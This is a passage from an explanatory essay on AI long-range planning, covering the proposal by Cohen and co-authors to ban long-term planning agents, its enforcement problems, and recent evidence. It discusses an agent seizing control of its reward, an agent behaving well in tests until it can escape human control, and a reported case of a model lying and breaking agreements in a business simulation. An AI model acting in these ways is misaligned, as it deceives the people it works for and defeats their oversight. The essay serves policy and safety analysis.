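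People can be patient too, or set up institutions that are. A university endowment can save for centuries, and its managers can use short-range AI to invest. The tests of stated time preference don't show that language models are reliably more patient than people. Patience would give AI an advantage over people only if AI systems kept the same goals for decades, controlled resources, and faced little risk of shutdown or replacement.

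### The proposal to restrict long-term planning agents

Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell think some planning agents are too dangerous to build. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science* in 2024, they define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to make plans and to prefer one plan over another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. They propose that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

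The main reason Cohen and his co-authors give involves an agent trained to maximise its reward over many years. If people can withhold the reward when they dislike what the agent does, a capable enough agent would have a strong incentive to take that power away from them. The researchers argue that the problem isn't limited to reinforcement learning, because people could also interfere with an agent that pursues some other long-term goal.

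They also argue that safety tests are unlikely to reveal the danger. An agent that recognises a test can behave well until it has a real opportunity to escape human control. Testers could give it such an opportunity, but then the test itself would be dangerous. If no test can show that such an agent is safe, a rule that lets developers build it and then test it gives little protection.

Regulators would find the definition hard to apply. They would have to decide how long a "long" horizon is, and they can't determine a system's horizon from its computing time or discount factor alone. The shop's agent might search only three weeks ahead but use a learned value estimate that covers years. The word "designed" also leaves a gap, because both of Christiano's routes produce long-term goals that nobody intended. An agent trained with MONA would also be hard to classify, since it ignores later rewards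 but learns from a supervisor who considers the distant future.

The capability limit is also difficult to set. If dangerous agents can hide what they can do, regulators can't reliably use tests to determine when an agent has become too capable. They could limit computing power instead, but Christiano guesses that each doubling of research effort would let developers reach the same capability with a quarter of the computing power. Regulators would need to keep lowering the limit, and other countries would have to do the same.

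How much developers would lose by obeying the ban depends on whether Barak and Edelman are right. If AI systems restricted to short horizons provide most of AI's value, developers would lose little. If long-term agents are much more useful, the ban would matter more but be harder to enforce, because companies and governments would have strong reasons to evade it. Barak and Edelman too recommend more work on short-horizon systems, which could help people monitor other AIs.

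### What the results of 2025 and 2026 bear on

The forecasting tournaments bear on the claim that people with AI tools can keep up with AI systems. In summer 2026, the best bots and a team of professional forecasters were almost level, and top forecasters already use AI for research. This fits what Barak and Edelman expect for questions that resolve within months. If the bots later took a clear lead, that would count against both their view and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. The tournaments provide no evidence about AI forecasts years ahead, where Barak and Edelman expect better information processing to stop being an advantage. The tournaments also leave out the conditional forecasts that planning requires, and AI systems have done worse at those.

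The task horizons METR measures have grown from minutes to at least 16 hours of skilled work, without developers having to train agents on year-long episodes. This weakens the claim that distant rewards make long tasks impractical for AI. METR's tasks don't test long-range strategy, so the growth doesn't show that AI has an advantage there.

The simulated vending businesses are closer to the essay's AI-run firm, but an agent can do well in them through good short-range decisions alone. Claude Opus 5's lies and broken agreements are more relevant to Christiano's argument than to the essay's, because an agent can gain from deceiving people without an exceptional long-range plan.

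None of these results compares the two firms that Barak and Edelman imagined. Researchers could make that comparison by giving the same simulated business to an AI working alone and to a person with AI advisers, and repeating the test over one, five and twenty simulated years. The simulation would need to include irreversible decisions and competitors who respond. If the AI's lead grew with the length of the simulation, even when the person could act just as quickly, that would be evidence of an advantage in long-range planning.
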